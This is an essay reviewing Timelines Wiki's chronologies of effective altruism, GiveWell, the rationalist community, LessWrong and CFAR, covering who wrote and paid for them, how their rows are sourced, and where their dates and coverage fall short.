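# Timelines Wiki's chronologies of effective altruism and the rationalist community

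## How the chronologies are written, sourced and paid for

Effective altruism is a social movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways to help others. Its causes include malaria, farm animal welfare and risks from artificial intelligence. Its best-known organizations include GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few to donors; the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and an online forum; and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice.

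The rationalist community grew up around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, whose writers wanted to study and improve human reasoning. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) runs workshops that teach people to reason better. Many rationalists are also effective altruists, and people in one or both movements did much of the early work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization founded in 2000, has been close to the rationalists from the start.

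Timelines Wiki is a website that presents the history of many subjects, including effective altruism and the rationalist community, as tables of dated events with footnotes. The wiki's term for these pages is "timeline", but "chronology" is clearer because people in AI safety often use "timeline" for forecasts.

Issa Rice hosts the site. Vipul Naik, who has long taken part in effective altruism's online discussions, pays for most of the writing. Rice says in *Portfolio of Issa Rice* that he wrote only a small fraction of the pages and that he thinks Sebastian Sanchez wrote most of them. Rice did, however, write the first versions of the chronologies of effective altruism, the rationalist community, CFAR and MIRI. Sanchez wrote the one on GiveWell.

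Rice likes the format because a writer can research events in any order. The writer can start out confused, enter each fact in the table by date, and still end up with an ordered history. Rice calls this a way of doing "due diligence" and thinks many people skip it, starting on a subject without knowing its basic events.

Naik's public ledger, *Contract work (all tasks) for Vipul Naik*, lists 947 paid tasks from 2015 to March 2024, with the worker, the date, the sum and often the size of the finished page. He began by paying people to write for Wikipedia. The first chronology was a history of Reddit, for which Alex K. Chen received $60 in May 2015. The wiki dates from March 2017, when Rice earned $200 for moving a batch of chronologies to it. Naik gives no reason for the move, but two earlier entries suggest that it was to keep Wikipedia editors from removing the work. In September 2016 he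 paid Chen $200 to work on many pages so that they would not be deleted from Wikipedia, as a chronology of the games company Valve had been. In February 2017 another Wikipedia editor undid Rice's addition of a table of grants.

### The parts of a page

The main part of a chronology is the "full timeline", a table with one row per event. In Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of effective altruism*, the columns give the date, event type, description and cause area, such as global health or animal welfare. Event types are short labels (formation, publication, conference, controversy) that help readers sort the table, though many rows in this timeline have none.

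A fuller page also has a short table called the "big picture", which divides the history into periods, and some sample questions the page can help answer. The effective altruism page has an empty "big picture" section and no sample questions. The GiveWell page has had both since at least 2020, including ten questions with guides to answering them.

The chronologies also include charts and figures. In 2021 Naik paid Sanchez about $4 a page to add counts of Google Scholar mentions to more than 200 of them. The effective altruism page has a table of these counts, but it is a poor guide to the movement. It lists 960 mentions of "effective altruism" for 1980, although according to the same page the name was chosen by a vote three decades later. Google Scholar must have matched the two words separately. The count is odd even as a rough estimate, because adding a third word, "economics", raises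 the 1980 figure to 1,330 when it should lower it.

The page ends with notes on how Rice built it and what it still lacks. The list of gaps is out of date, since two of its items already have rows: a dispute over meat at an effective altruism conference and a much-discussed 2019 post about failed job applications. The list also includes the debate over "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate), which has no row of its own.

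### One row and its evidence

The row for September 17, 2012 is one sentence on the creation of r/EffectiveAltruism, a discussion board on Reddit. Rice cites the board's public list of moderators, where Reddit displays the board's age. His footnote quotes the wording, "a community for 6 years", and gives an exact time, 19:00:22 UTC on September 17, 2012, and the day he looked, June 15, 2019.

A machine recorded that time, so the date is about as reliable as any on the wiki. It is the date somebody registered the board, which may be well before anyone used it. The row for an older board, r/smartgiving, gives a date of November 27, 2011, based on the same kind of evidence. Rice describes it as the original board about effective altruism, with a question mark in brackets. He was right to add the question mark, because the timestamp supports the date but doesn't show that the board was the first.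 For the launch of the Effective Altruism Blog, he had only an archived copy from June 25, 2013, which proves that the blog existed by then, and he wrote "around this time".

Timelines Wiki's *Detail construction for full timeline in timelines*, a guide for the wiki's writers, calls for enough references for a reader to verify each concrete fact, always including the primary source. It also calls for a self-contained description covering what led to the event, why it mattered, what came of it and who the people were. The subreddit row easily meets the standard for references but provides almost none of this description.

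The guide also warns against relying on an organization's own selection of evidence, using GiveWell as an example. GiveWell's page of outside comments cites the book *Half the Sky* as suggesting that donors consult GiveWell. Reviews of the book show that it also suggested Charity Navigator, a rival evaluator with which GiveWell had traded criticism. A timeline row based only on GiveWell's quotation would be accurate but would overstate GiveWell's standing at the time.

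### Text from a deleted Wikipedia page

Rice first kept the effective altruism chronology as a draft in his user area on the English Wikipedia. Timelines Wiki has a copy of that draft, and Wikipedia has since deleted the original. The copy keeps Wikipedia's licence, Creative Commons Attribution/Share-Alike, which lets anyone reuse and change the text if they give credit and release their version on the same terms.

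The deletion matters more for tracing the text, because it removed the draft's public edit history, which could show who wrote which sentence. Rice had quoted passages from other Wikipedia articles, and he concedes in the build note that their origins are now hard to check. Retrieval dates in some footnotes still give clues. The row on GiveWell's founding cites a web page retrieved on September 13, 2011, and the row on the founding of 80,000 Hours has a retrieval date in October 2012. Timelines Wiki did not exist until 2017, and most of the page's dated footnotes are from 2019, so those two rows very probably come from older Wikipedia articles. If Wikipedia and Timelines Wiki give the same date for such an event, they should be counted as one source.

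The draft may be recoverable. In 2016 Naik paid Rice $20 to retrieve a deleted Wikipedia page on another organization, Animal Charity Evaluators, from an administrator.

### What the work cost

Up to March 2024, the ledger lists $51,848 for new pages on the wiki and $12,511 for expanding old ones. Naik paid all but about $6,600 of the amount for new pages. He also pays Rice for running the site. In 2023 he paid Rice $220 for hosting, on top of the server bill.

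| Page | Writer | Finished | Payer | Sum | Rows | Per row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Rice | July 2017 | Naik | $250 | not listed | – |
| CFAR | Rice | July 2017 | Naik | $50 | not listed | – |
| AI safety | Rice | October 2017 | Naik | $170 | 83 | $2.05 |
| GiveWell, first version | Sanchez | March 2018 | Naik | $240 | 73 | $3.29 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Rice | March 2018 | Alex Flint | $300 | 150 | $2.00 |
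| Rationalist community | Rice | May 2018 | Naik | $70 | 42 | $1.67 |
| GiveWell, expansion | Sanchez | May 2020 | Naik | $200 | 95 added | $2.11 |
| Effective altruism | Rice | June 2022 | Naik | $210 | 75 | $2.80 |
| Existential risk | Sanchez | November 2022 | Future Fund | $1,200 | 287 | $4.18 |
| Utilitarianism | Sanchez | November 2023 | Future Fund | $740 | 126 | $5.87 |

The prices per row are payments divided by the number of rows, and they slightly overstate what a row cost. The $200 for the GiveWell expansion, for instance, also paid for charts, sample questions and a new "big picture" section. There is no payment for a page on LessWrong, the Centre for Effective Altruism or 80,000 Hours, so the coverage of them that Naik paid for is in rows on broader pages.

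The ledger entry for the effective altruism page also shows why the page is out of date. Rice worked on it in 2019, lost interest, and was paid $60 plus $7.50 an hour for 20 hours in 2022, when Sanchez was tentatively going to take over. The ledger lists no later payment for the page. The full timeline still describes a June 2019 conference as "scheduled" and a book due that September as "planned for publication".

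The Future Fund, a grantmaker funded by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had a regranting programme that let chosen people direct some of its money. Under an agreement with the programme, Sanchez earned twice Naik's usual rate for chronologies of existential risk, nuclear risk, utilitarianism and transhumanism, and one and a half times that rate for one on encyclopedias. He earned $5,140 for the five pages, which would have earned him $2,720 at Naik's usual rate.

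### How events come to have rows

Naik pays roughly by size. He describes one fee as "higher than normal for a timeline of this size", and he and Rice had planned on $90 for 60 rows for a page on private foundations. Sanchez earned $2 or $3 for small updates of a single event. Workers paid this way earn more for their time by covering events that are quick to find and easy to date, such as a launch, a conference or a blog post. A slow change of opinion takes longer to research and may not yield a row.

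The pages probably do lean that way, but payment may not be the cause. According to Timelines Wiki's *Representativeness of events in timelines*, most writers add events as they read and follow references, so easily found events with definite dates appear more often. Unpaid writers would do the same. The ledger also shows no sign of padding. In 2017 Sanchez stopped work on a Sierra Club page at half the planned $200 because good histories already existed, and Rice's pay for the effective altruism page depended on hours worked, which removed the incentive to add easy rows.

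The funder comes from within the movement, which raises a different concern. The funder's influence is clearest in which pages exist. Writers earned double pay for the four subjects, all of interest to effective altruists, and less for encyclopedias, a more general subject. Naik does not explain the difference.

Influence on the contents is harder to show. Two rows on the effective altruism page concern Naik's own posts to the movement's Facebook group. One, from March 2014, drew more than 100 comments. The other, from November 2015, disputed some claims about the movement's growth, and its row lists no response. A historian without ties to Naik might well have left it out. Rice is also an insider, and writes that he always thought reducing existential risk more important than global health. Still, the chronologies include embarrassing events, such as the deceptive online promotion of GiveWell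 by its founders. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, Naik himself paid Sanchez $710 for a chronology of the collapse.

Written rules would make such choices easier to check. Timelines Wiki's *Inclusion criteria for full timeline in timelines* recommends that each page have its own rules, such as a $50 million minimum for grants on the Gates Foundation page. It recommends putting routine staff changes and small donations in separate databases, and sets a soft limit of 500 rows. It also recommends including events that an organization would leave out of its own history, such as the registration of a website, the first mention of an idea on a blog, or the activities of competitors. This is why GiveWell's early blog posts have rows.

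These are general principles, and pages often lack specific rules. The effective altruism page has none. The MIRI page also had none in 2024, when Naik, who signs his reviews with his first name, reviewed additions by a contributor called Hith. In September, Vipul (2024), in *Talk:Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, asked for explicit criteria based on the page's existing practice and the general guide. He repeated the request word for word in December. He also thought that one row highlighted a minor project only because it came first in a list of five, and that many descriptions read like ChatGPT, with a "triumphalist PR tone". He suspected that MIRI's standing in AI safety had declined, but could not see this in the chronology. That is harder to fix, because such a decline has no date and therefore no natural row.

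Timelines Wiki's *Timeline coherence and editorial vision* encourages writers to include rows that stretch a timeline's inclusion criteria if they reveal an unexpected connection, and gives writers the most freedom over the period before the subject existed. On the effective altruism page, that period begins with Peter Singer's 1971 essay on famine, so it was largely up to Rice which precursors of the movement to include.

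Readers therefore can't conclude much from row counts. Timelines Wiki warns against using a chronology to judge whether an organization did more in one period than in another, unless the page lists every relevant event. Comparisons between pages are even less reliable. The page on the Niskanen Center, a think tank with a handful of publications, lists all the major ones, while the page on the Ludwig von Mises Institute, which has hundreds of books, at first listed none because Rice had no way to tell which mattered. The difference between GiveWell's 169 rows in 2020 and the rationalist community's 42 in 2018 likewise reflects different writers and budgets.

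It is hard to tell how much anyone relies on the pages. In 2018 Naik paid Rice $119 to think of ways to attract readers, and one result was a subreddit for the wiki. A few outsiders valued the work enough to pay for it. Peter Hurford, who helped run the survey of effective altruists, commissioned five pages for $1,150, mostly on diseases and environmentalism. The best-documented use is by Rice himself, who once answered a question about CFAR's history using his existing chronology and some internet searches.

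## What the pages record about effective altruism, GiveWell, the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours

Timelines Wiki's page on effective altruism has about 75 rows, running from an essay that the philosopher Peter Singer wrote in 1971 to a book due out in September 2019. More than a third of the rows are dated 2014 or 2015.

### Precursors and a three-year gap

Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" argued that people in rich countries should give far more to humanitarian causes than their culture expects. He used refugees from the Bangladesh Liberation War as his example, but the argument is general. The next row, dated 25 years later, covers *Living High and Letting Die*, in which the philosopher Peter Unger praised academics who leave for well-paid business jobs and donate most of the extra income. Effective altruists later called this earning to give, though Rice's row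 doesn't make the connection.

Rice included the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (2002) and the Against Malaria Foundation (2004) because GiveWell later recommended them. Neither row links the founders to the ideas of Singer or Unger. The first signs of a community appear in 2006, when Brian Tomasik posted his essays on utilitarianism and Seth Baum started a utilitarian blog called Felicifia. GiveWell follows in 2007.

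The page then has no entries between late 2007 and December 24, 2010, when the blogger Scott Alexander published an essay on efficient charity, although people were organizing in those years. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Felicifia* records that users discussed software for a new forum in September 2008 and launched the forum about a month later. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, started in Oxford in 2009, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our history*.

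### Three founding dates

Rice's row for Giving What We Can has it "soft-launching" in February 2011. He cites *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* (2014), a post by William MacAskill, who was running Giving What We Can in 2011 and co-founded 80,000 Hours. MacAskill writes that the Giving What We Can community was growing, and in the next sentence that 80,000 Hours had soft-launched in February 2011. Rice evidently gave the date to the wrong organization, so the Centre's date of 2009 for Giving What We Can should stand.

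Rice dates 80,000 Hours to October 2011, citing the organization's history page. But the previous row, for August, has its leaders deciding to incorporate jointly with Giving What We Can, so its work must have begun before October. The EA Forum's wiki gives July 2011 instead, and adds that the organization used the name High Impact Careers for "a year or so".

The forum's "year or so" fits MacAskill's date better than the forum's own. According to MacAskill, the team still had its old name on October 13, 2011. The name 80,000 Hours was in use by March 2012, when Jeff Kaufman included it in a list of groups in *A Name for a Movement?* (2012). The old name therefore lasted eight to thirteen months if the team started in February 2011, but eight at most if it started in July. Most likely, the team started quietly in February 2011 and changed its name late that year or early the next. October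 may be the date of a public launch, but nothing in these accounts explains July.

Sources date the Centre's founding to either 2011 or 2012, and both years are defensible. According to the Wikipedia article *Centre for Effective Altruism*, the organization adopted its name in 2011 and registered as a charity in 2012. Rice includes no row for the Centre's founding, only the August decision to incorporate and the vote on its name.

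### The vote on a name

The two Oxford groups wanted a joint charity, with the working title "High Impact Alliance", so that they could employ staff. They also wanted a word for people who try to do as much good as they can, because the usual term was the joking "super-hardcore do-gooder". Members brainstormed combinations of words such as "rational" or "efficient" with "altruism" or "charity", and on December 5, 2011 they voted on a shortlist that included the Rational Altruist Network and the Big Visions Network. The Centre for Effective Altruism won clearly. MacAskill recalls pushing for "effective altruism" and that nobody felt strongly.

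Rice covers the naming in two rows and correctly notes that nobody planned for the term to become the movement's name. MacAskill had expected the Centre to be a legal entity with no public presence. The date of the vote is therefore when the organization got its name, and the movement took longer to settle on one. In March 2012 Kaufman listed "Effective Altruism" as one of eight candidates and leaned towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving". In February 2013 he added a note that the community seemed to have standardized on "Effective Altruism".

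Readers of MacAskill's post pointed to earlier uses of the phrase, in a wiki page from January 2003 titled "EffectiveAltruism" and by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used "effective altruist" in 2007. Yudkowsky thought that crediting him with coining the term might be too generous. Rice includes neither use. *Timeline of nonprofit evaluation*, also on Timelines Wiki, dates the movement's emergence "with its current name" to the late 2000s, which is too early going by Kaufman's evidence.

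### What Rice chose to cover from 2012

Organizers held Effective Altruism Summits in 2013 and 2014 and renamed the event Effective Altruism Global in 2015. For later years, the pages have rows only for the Effective Altruism Global conferences in San Francisco. The Effective Altruism Forum opened on September 10, 2014, with software based on LessWrong's. Volunteers ran it until the Centre for Effective Altruism took over in July 2017, and a new version followed in October 2018.

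The Centre's history confirms the years for the 2015 conference and the new forum. Rice dates the closure of EA Ventures, a scheme for funding new projects, to late 2016 or early 2017, and the Centre gives the year as 2016.

The general page, however, has little on the Centre and 80,000 Hours. Only two rows name the Centre, one on the vote and one on the forum's transfer. Six name 80,000 Hours, four of them from 2011. The page has no row for the Centre's 2016 merger with Giving What We Can, or for Effective Altruism Funds, which the Centre launched in 2017 and which granted $9.8 million in 2019. Yet it has three rows on the reorganizations of a project on wild animal suffering, probably because Rice copied several rows from the wiki's chronology of that subject.

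Some of the missing history is on other pages. Rice lists the founding of Animal Charity Evaluators in 2012 without details. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Animal Charity Evaluators* adds that the organization began as a division of 80,000 Hours called Effective Animal Activism.

Rice covered online discussion generously. Six rows, all from 2014 and 2015, mention the movement's Facebook group. He retrieved most of the links in mid-June 2019, so the cluster may reflect what he was reading that week as much as where the movement argued. One of the more useful rows records Yudkowsky arguing against the use of "flow-through effects", the indirect benefits of a good deed, and a reply from GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky. A less useful one mentions a discussion about "seeming cool" but gives no participant, position or outcome.

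Two of the six are the rows about Naik's own posts. In the 2014 post, he argued that people on modest incomes, say under $30,000 a year, should build up savings before they start donating. The full timeline mentions no other sum of money, which is odd for a history of a movement concerned with giving.

### Disputes over criticism and jobs

The page covers disputes best when both sides are named. In November 2013, Ken Berger, the head of Charity Navigator, and Robert Penna, a consultant, attacked the movement as "elitist philanthropy". MacAskill replied eight days later, and Rice cites both articles.

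The row on systemic change is weaker. Critics often complained that effective altruists ignore political and economic reform. Rice cites an answer from 80,000 Hours, "Effective altruists love systemic change", and Alexander's essay "Beware Systemic Change", but he names no critic. He also dates the exchange to between July and September 2015 but, in a footnote, dates Alexander's essay to July 30, 2016, so one of the two must be wrong.

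Two rows on jobs are related, though Rice doesn't link them. In November 2015, 80,000 Hours urged readers to worry more about shortages of talent than of funding. In February 2019, an anonymous effective altruist posted about applying for 20 jobs at effective altruist and related organizations and getting none of them. The post drew more than 170 comments and became the most upvoted in the forum's history. According to the row, it also led others to write follow-up posts, of which Rice cites sixteen. One of these is dated February 21, five days before the post that supposedly prompted it. Rice seems to have counted some posts as follow-ups because they were on the same subject.

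### The Google Scholar counts

The page's inflated count of "effective altruism" for 1980 very probably comes from a search without quotation marks. The University of Arkansas Libraries' *Getting Better Results with Google Scholar* explains that the search engine joins unquoted words with AND, so *flower pot* finds any document containing both "flower" and "pot". An unquoted search for *effective altruism* would therefore count a 1980 paper on altruism in animals that also contained the word "effective". *Using Google Scholar*, by Lin, Ravaei and Yan, shows the number of results falling when quotation marks restrict a search to the exact phrase.

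The trend in the yearly count, like its level, is a misleading measure of effective altruism's growth. The count rose more than elevenfold, to 11,100, between 1980 and 2010, before the Oxford vote, but only by about a fifth between 2012 and 2020, when the movement was spreading under its new name. The rise more likely reflects the growth of academic publishing, or of Google's coverage of it.

Longer searches also give higher counts in years other than 1980. Adding "economics" raises the count in 16 of the table's 17 years, and adding "psychology" raises it in 15.

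Timelines Wiki's *Visual and numerical data in timelines* recommends Google Scholar for subjects that scholars write about and that have well-defined, unambiguous names. "Effective altruism" meets these criteria if it is searched in quotation marks. Repeating the search that way would take little effort and might make the table usable, although according to the same guide, counts for the latest three to five years are often incomplete.

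### GiveWell's money and travels

Timelines Wiki's page on GiveWell, by Sanchez, is far more detailed, especially about money. It starts with the founders, Karnofsky, who graduated from Harvard in 2003, and Elie Hassenfeld, who graduated from Columbia in 2004. Both went to work at hedge funds. In 2006, at a fund in Connecticut, they and their colleagues formed a "charity club" in which each member picked a cause and used data to look for the best charities working on it.

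According to GiveWell, the two left their jobs in 2007, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and made GiveWell a full-time project. Sanchez sensibly labels the club a "prelude". It is easy to confuse the club with GiveWell itself, and an AI-generated abstract of Sanchez's *Timeline of GiveWell* in Pablo Stafforini's online catalogue gives 2006 as GiveWell's starting year.

The effective altruism page has a row on the founders' "astroturfing" in late 2007, when they promoted GiveWell on blogs and forums, including the discussion site MetaFilter, and passed the promotion off as spontaneous public support. Rice cites a *New York Times* article whose headline is about GiveWell's board punishing a founder, but he leaves the punishment out of the row. GiveWell acknowledges the episode in its public list of mistakes, under the milder heading "Overaggressive and inappropriate marketing". Sanchez's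 source for the founders' degrees is a MetaFilter thread titled "GiveWell, or Give 'em Hell?"

Most of the grants on the GiveWell page come from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Many are "incubation grants", which support groups that might one day join the short list of top charities GiveWell recommends to donors. One recipient, New Incentives, pays cash to families who meet certain conditions. The page lists grants to it of $100,000 in March 2015, $300,000 a year later, $368,587 in November 2016 and $820,000 in April 2017.

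The last of these grants was for payments that encourage child immunization. The change of programme evidently came with the November 2016 grant, which is titled "Exit Grant and Immunizations Pilot" in the footnote. Sanchez describes that grant's purpose only in general terms.

An editor later changed the label "incubation grant" to "grantmaking". Sorting the table by event type now groups these experimental grants with $25 million for GiveDirectly, a charity that GiveWell already recommended and that has its own chronology on the wiki.

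The rows on site visits are most useful when read alongside those on grants. In January 2017 a Georgetown University team received $900,000 for Zusha!, a road safety campaign. GiveWell staff travelled to Rwanda, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Kenya that winter, partly to visit Zusha! as a contender for top charity. Other rows record staff visits to India in 2013, Ethiopia in 2015 and Ghana in 2016. Sanchez gives the destination and purpose of these trips but not the staff's conclusions.

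His dates need checking too. He dates a GiveWell study of geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate) to September 2014, but the blog post he cites has the date October 16, 2013 in its web address. He dates a report to September 2017, but its web address is from March 2018.

The row on the launch of GiveWell's new website in September 2016 cites Naik's own notes on what the redesign cost. *GiveWell*, a page on Naik's website, discloses his dealings with the organization so that readers of his writings have the context. His involvement matters little for a launch date, but a reader would have to open the footnote to learn that the wiki's main funder is also the source for the row.

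### From GiveWell Labs to Open Philanthropy

The GiveWell page also covers what became the movement's largest funder. Coefficient Giving's *Our History* traces the funder to 2011, when Moskovitz and Tuna were setting up Good Ventures and went to GiveWell for guidance. GiveWell continued to recommend proven global health charities to individual donors, while a new project, GiveWell Labs, looked into any cause that seemed unusually promising and favoured problems that were important, neglected and possible to make progress on.

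Sanchez's rows record that Good Ventures gave GiveWell $20,000 in June 2013 to research the history of philanthropy and openings in policy advocacy, that GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014, and that the project became an independent organization on June 1, 2017. Coefficient Giving confirms the years 2014 and 2017 and says it chose to be a limited liability company so that it could fund more than tax-exempt American charities. The effective altruism page covers all this in one row for 2011, so a reader of that page alone wouldn't learn that Open Philanthropy and GiveWell had separated.

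### After 2019

Both pages describe the organizations as much smaller than they are now. Open Philanthropy had directed nearly $1 billion in grants by late 2019 and over $4 billion by mid-2025. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November, by which time it advised several large donors instead of mainly one. The rows that Sanchez added to the GiveWell page end in November 2019. GiveWell tracked $141 million to its recommended charities and incubation grants in 2018, and it now expects its grantmaking in 2026 to approach or exceed $1 billion.

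The most serious omission is the collapse of FTX in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was briefly the Centre's director of development in late 2017, and his money paid for the Future Fund's grants to effective altruist projects.

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of FTX collapse* covers the collapse almost minute by minute. The first post about the crisis on the Effective Altruism Forum appeared on November 8 at 5:23 p.m. UTC. Two days later Karnofsky wrote that the funds Open Philanthropy directed had no exposure to FTX, but that Open Philanthropy might have to become more selective if FTX's money disappeared. Within three hours the entire Future Fund team had resigned, warning that it would be unable to honour many promised grants. On November 30 CNBC reported that Effective Ventures, the charity formerly called the Centre for Effective Altruism, had filed a "serious incident report"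 with the British charity regulator.

Unlike the general page, this one has written inclusion criteria. Sanchez chose forum posts by their upvotes, their comments and whether they were the first of their kind. A notice at the top discloses that the Future Fund paid for other pages on the wiki.

Its guide for readers is less reliable. It directs anyone interested in the movement to rows labeled "Impact on effective altruism". Someone who read only those rows would miss the resignation of the Future Fund team, labeled "Team (resignation)", and the first posts on whether charities might have to return their grants, labeled "Grantmaking".

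The page is also unfinished. Naik warned when announcing it on the forum that it still needed proofreading and fact-checking. The page ends with Bankman-Fried's release on bail in December 2022 and a court hearing set for the following month, so it doesn't cover his trial. It still has more on the crisis than the Centre's own history, whose 2022 entry reports a fivefold rise in connections made at its events and doesn't mention FTX.

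## What the pages record about the rationalist community, LessWrong and CFAR

The rationalist community started on mailing lists, years before it had a name. Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* on Timelines Wiki has 47 rows, dated from November 1996 to October 2017. The first row is for "Staring into the Singularity", an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong. In January 1998 Wei Dai announced a mailing list on modal realism, the view that all possible worlds are as real as ours. SL4, a list about transhumanism, superintelligent AI and threats to humanity's survival, followed in February 2000.

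Rice dates the first email on the SL4 mailing list to February 6, 2000, citing the list's archive. LessWrong's page on its history dates the list to "around 2001" but explains why it mattered. Yudkowsky found the people there unable to think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence. He then worked on AI safety, made less progress than he wanted, and decided to teach reasoning first so that others could help. Rice omits this history, going straight from MIRI's founding in July 2000 to the start of the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006.

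Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote most of Overcoming Bias, although an early snapshot that Rice found lists 21 contributors, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The row for November 17, 2008 contains only two links, both about *Whither OB*, a post under which readers debated whether the blog should become a community site. One reader called the blog the "Robin and Eliezer show" and doubted that it was worth remaking without them, but added that Reddit's code, which LessWrong's developers later used, could be a good place to start. Several readers worried that voting would lead to groupthink or mob rule.

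### Dating the launch of LessWrong

Rice's rows give three exact dates that could count as the start of LessWrong, and each depends on a different kind of evidence.

The earliest date is December 10, 2008, when somebody registered the domain lesswrong.com. Like a Reddit board's timestamp, the registry's record is reliable but shows only when somebody reserved the name. The site launched eleven weeks later.

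The second date, February 26, 2009, comes from Yudkowsky's announcement on Overcoming Bias, *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story… at Less Wrong* (Yudkowsky, 2009). He told readers that a beta version was live, without any of the old posts, and that only administrators could post for now. A founder's contemporary announcement is good evidence that the public could use the site by then. The day depends on the time zone. GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong, gives the time as 4:06 a.m. UTC on February 27, which was still the evening of February 26 in California.

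The software was running slightly earlier. GreaterWrong lists a post called "Image Test" from just after midnight UTC on February 26, and the discussion Yudkowsky was advertising is dated February 25. But post dates can mislead about the site's age, because LessWrong later imported many posts from Overcoming Bias with their original dates. GreaterWrong's archive menu goes back to 2005, years before LessWrong began.

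The third date is March 5, 2009, when Yudkowsky (2009), in *Posting now enabled*, opened posting to anyone whose comments had earned at least 20 upvotes. For a "community blog", this is arguably the real opening. It probably also explains why the EA Forum's wiki dates Yudkowsky's founding of LessWrong to "early March 2009". One of the wiki's sources is Scott Alexander's essay "Five years and one week of Less Wrong", dated March 13, 2014, which puts the start at March 6, 2009.

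Some sources also give February 1, 2009 as the launch date, but nothing in this evidence is dated to that day. In late January, Yudkowsky estimated that one to two weeks of work remained. Somebody probably knew only the month and entered the 1st because a form required a full date.

February 26 is therefore the best single date for the launch, and March 5 is when ordinary users could start writing posts. The chronology doesn't explain this, because its March 5 row is another pair of bare links. The ledger lists 42 rows for the page in May 2018, five fewer than the page has now. Five rows on the launch and the debate before it are unfinished notes, four of them bare links and one a pasted quotation. Rice probably added these five rows after May 2018 and never wrote them up.

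One of those links could have helped Rice with a question on his list of missing material. He had heard that a poll decided the name "Less Wrong" but couldn't find the poll. His row for January 27, 2009 links to a post where a reader mentions in the comments voting for LessWrong.com because it was easier to remember. The comment supports the story of a poll but doesn't include the other options, which Rice also wanted to know.

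### Downvotes and an unrecorded decline

The fears about voting were partly right. Five rows from 2014 to 2016 are about downvotes. In June 2014 users began to discuss people who harassed others by mass-downvoting their comments. Moderators banned one user for this that July and another in December 2015, and a year later the site temporarily disabled downvoting. The chronology doesn't record whether downvoting came back.

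In one of the five, for December 2014, the first banned user "apparently" returns under a new name. Rice's source is another user's post asking whether this had happened, so the date is probably that of the accusation, and the user may have returned earlier.

No row covers LessWrong's decline. The reader learns of it only from a 2016 entry about CFAR's Anna Salamon and others beginning the "LessWrong revival", which has no month or footnote. Naik noticed the same problem on the MIRI page.

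The other histories do cover the decline but disagree about when it began. LessWrong's own page dates the peak in activity to 2011–13, when the site reached over 15,000 pageviews a day, and the low point to 2016–17. Ruben Bloom's *A Brief History of LessWrong* (2019) puts the decline in 2015 and 2016. The EA Forum's wiki puts its start around 2013, when Alexander started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, and Yudkowsky "switched his primary focus to writing fan fiction".

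Rice's dates help test these explanations. He dates Alexander's first post on Slate Star Codex to February 13, 2013, which fits the wiki's account, although his footnote dates the same post to September 2014. The fan fiction explanation fits less well. Yudkowsky published the first chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in February 2010, before the site's peak, and the last in March 2015. He may well have spent more time on it from 2013, but the story and the site both did well during the story's first few years.

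LessWrong's own, broader explanation is that more of the community was meeting in person in the San Francisco Bay Area, CFAR was developing its techniques mostly offline, and MIRI had enough supporters for Yudkowsky to return to research. Prominent writers also preferred blogs where they didn't have to ask whether a subject suited LessWrong.

The chronology is good at showing where people went online. It has rows for a Slate Star Codex board on Reddit (February 2014), a Reddit board for mocking rationalists (August 2015) and a LessWrong group on the chat service Slack (September 2015). Rice lists local meetups and group houses as missing, although they were part of the same move away from the site. Such places may have no rows because a group house, unlike a Reddit board, has no public creation date.

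Figures for LessWrong's traffic would also help. Rice's portfolio includes an analysis of the site's traffic from February 2009 to January 2017, but the chronology's charts cover only Google searches, mentions in books and Wikipedia pageviews.

### The relaunch and what is missing

Like the launch, the relaunch has several possible dates. Somebody registered a temporary domain, lesserwrong.com, on May 30, 2017. A welcome post followed on June 18 and a public beta on September 20. Bloom says that a team led by Oliver Habryka had taken over, and that LessWrong had full-time developers for the first time. According to a note on LessWrong's old "About" page, the original site ran until March 2018, five months after Rice's last row. The CFAR chronology supports this indirectly, because its footnotes from late February 2018 still link to posts at lesserwrong.com.

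The "big picture" section of Rice's timeline is empty, but an older account, LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong*, could fill it. That page tells a connected story under the headings "Prehistory", "Founding", "Golden age", "Diaspora" and "Today", but it is imprecise about dates. It says Yudkowsky finished the Sequences, his main series of essays, "at some point". It also puts the whole of his Harry Potter story in the golden age, although by Rice's dates the story ended two years after the diaspora began. The two pages work best together, with *History of Less Wrong* providing the periods and causes and Rice's timeline providing the dates.

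Rice's long list of missing topics includes the decision theories that LessWrong's writers developed, a ban on discussing AI in the site's early days, and several controversies. Some rows also leave out what made an event important. The row for July 23, 2010 gives the title of the post behind "Roko's basilisk", the idea that a future AI might punish people who knew it could exist but didn't help to create it. It doesn't mention that Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject, which is largely why the idea became famous.

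The first related link, to a chronology of "the rationalist movement", may mislead readers because LessWrong's history uses the same phrase for the people who left the site. Timelines Wiki's *Talk:Timeline of the rationalist movement* makes clear that the chronology covers an older, different movement. Neither the related links nor Rice's portfolio includes a chronology of LessWrong itself.

### CFAR's three names

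Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* runs from 2011 to October 2020. Rice wrote the first version, and Naik later added a lot to it. The page is more complete than the one on the rationalist community, though its "big picture" section is also empty.

CFAR's articles of incorporation, dated July 18, 2011, are for a "Feynman Foundation". People called it the "Rationality Group" or "Rationality Org" in conversation until May 8, 2012, when MIRI published a progress report with the new name. The legal name changed on July 10, 2012.

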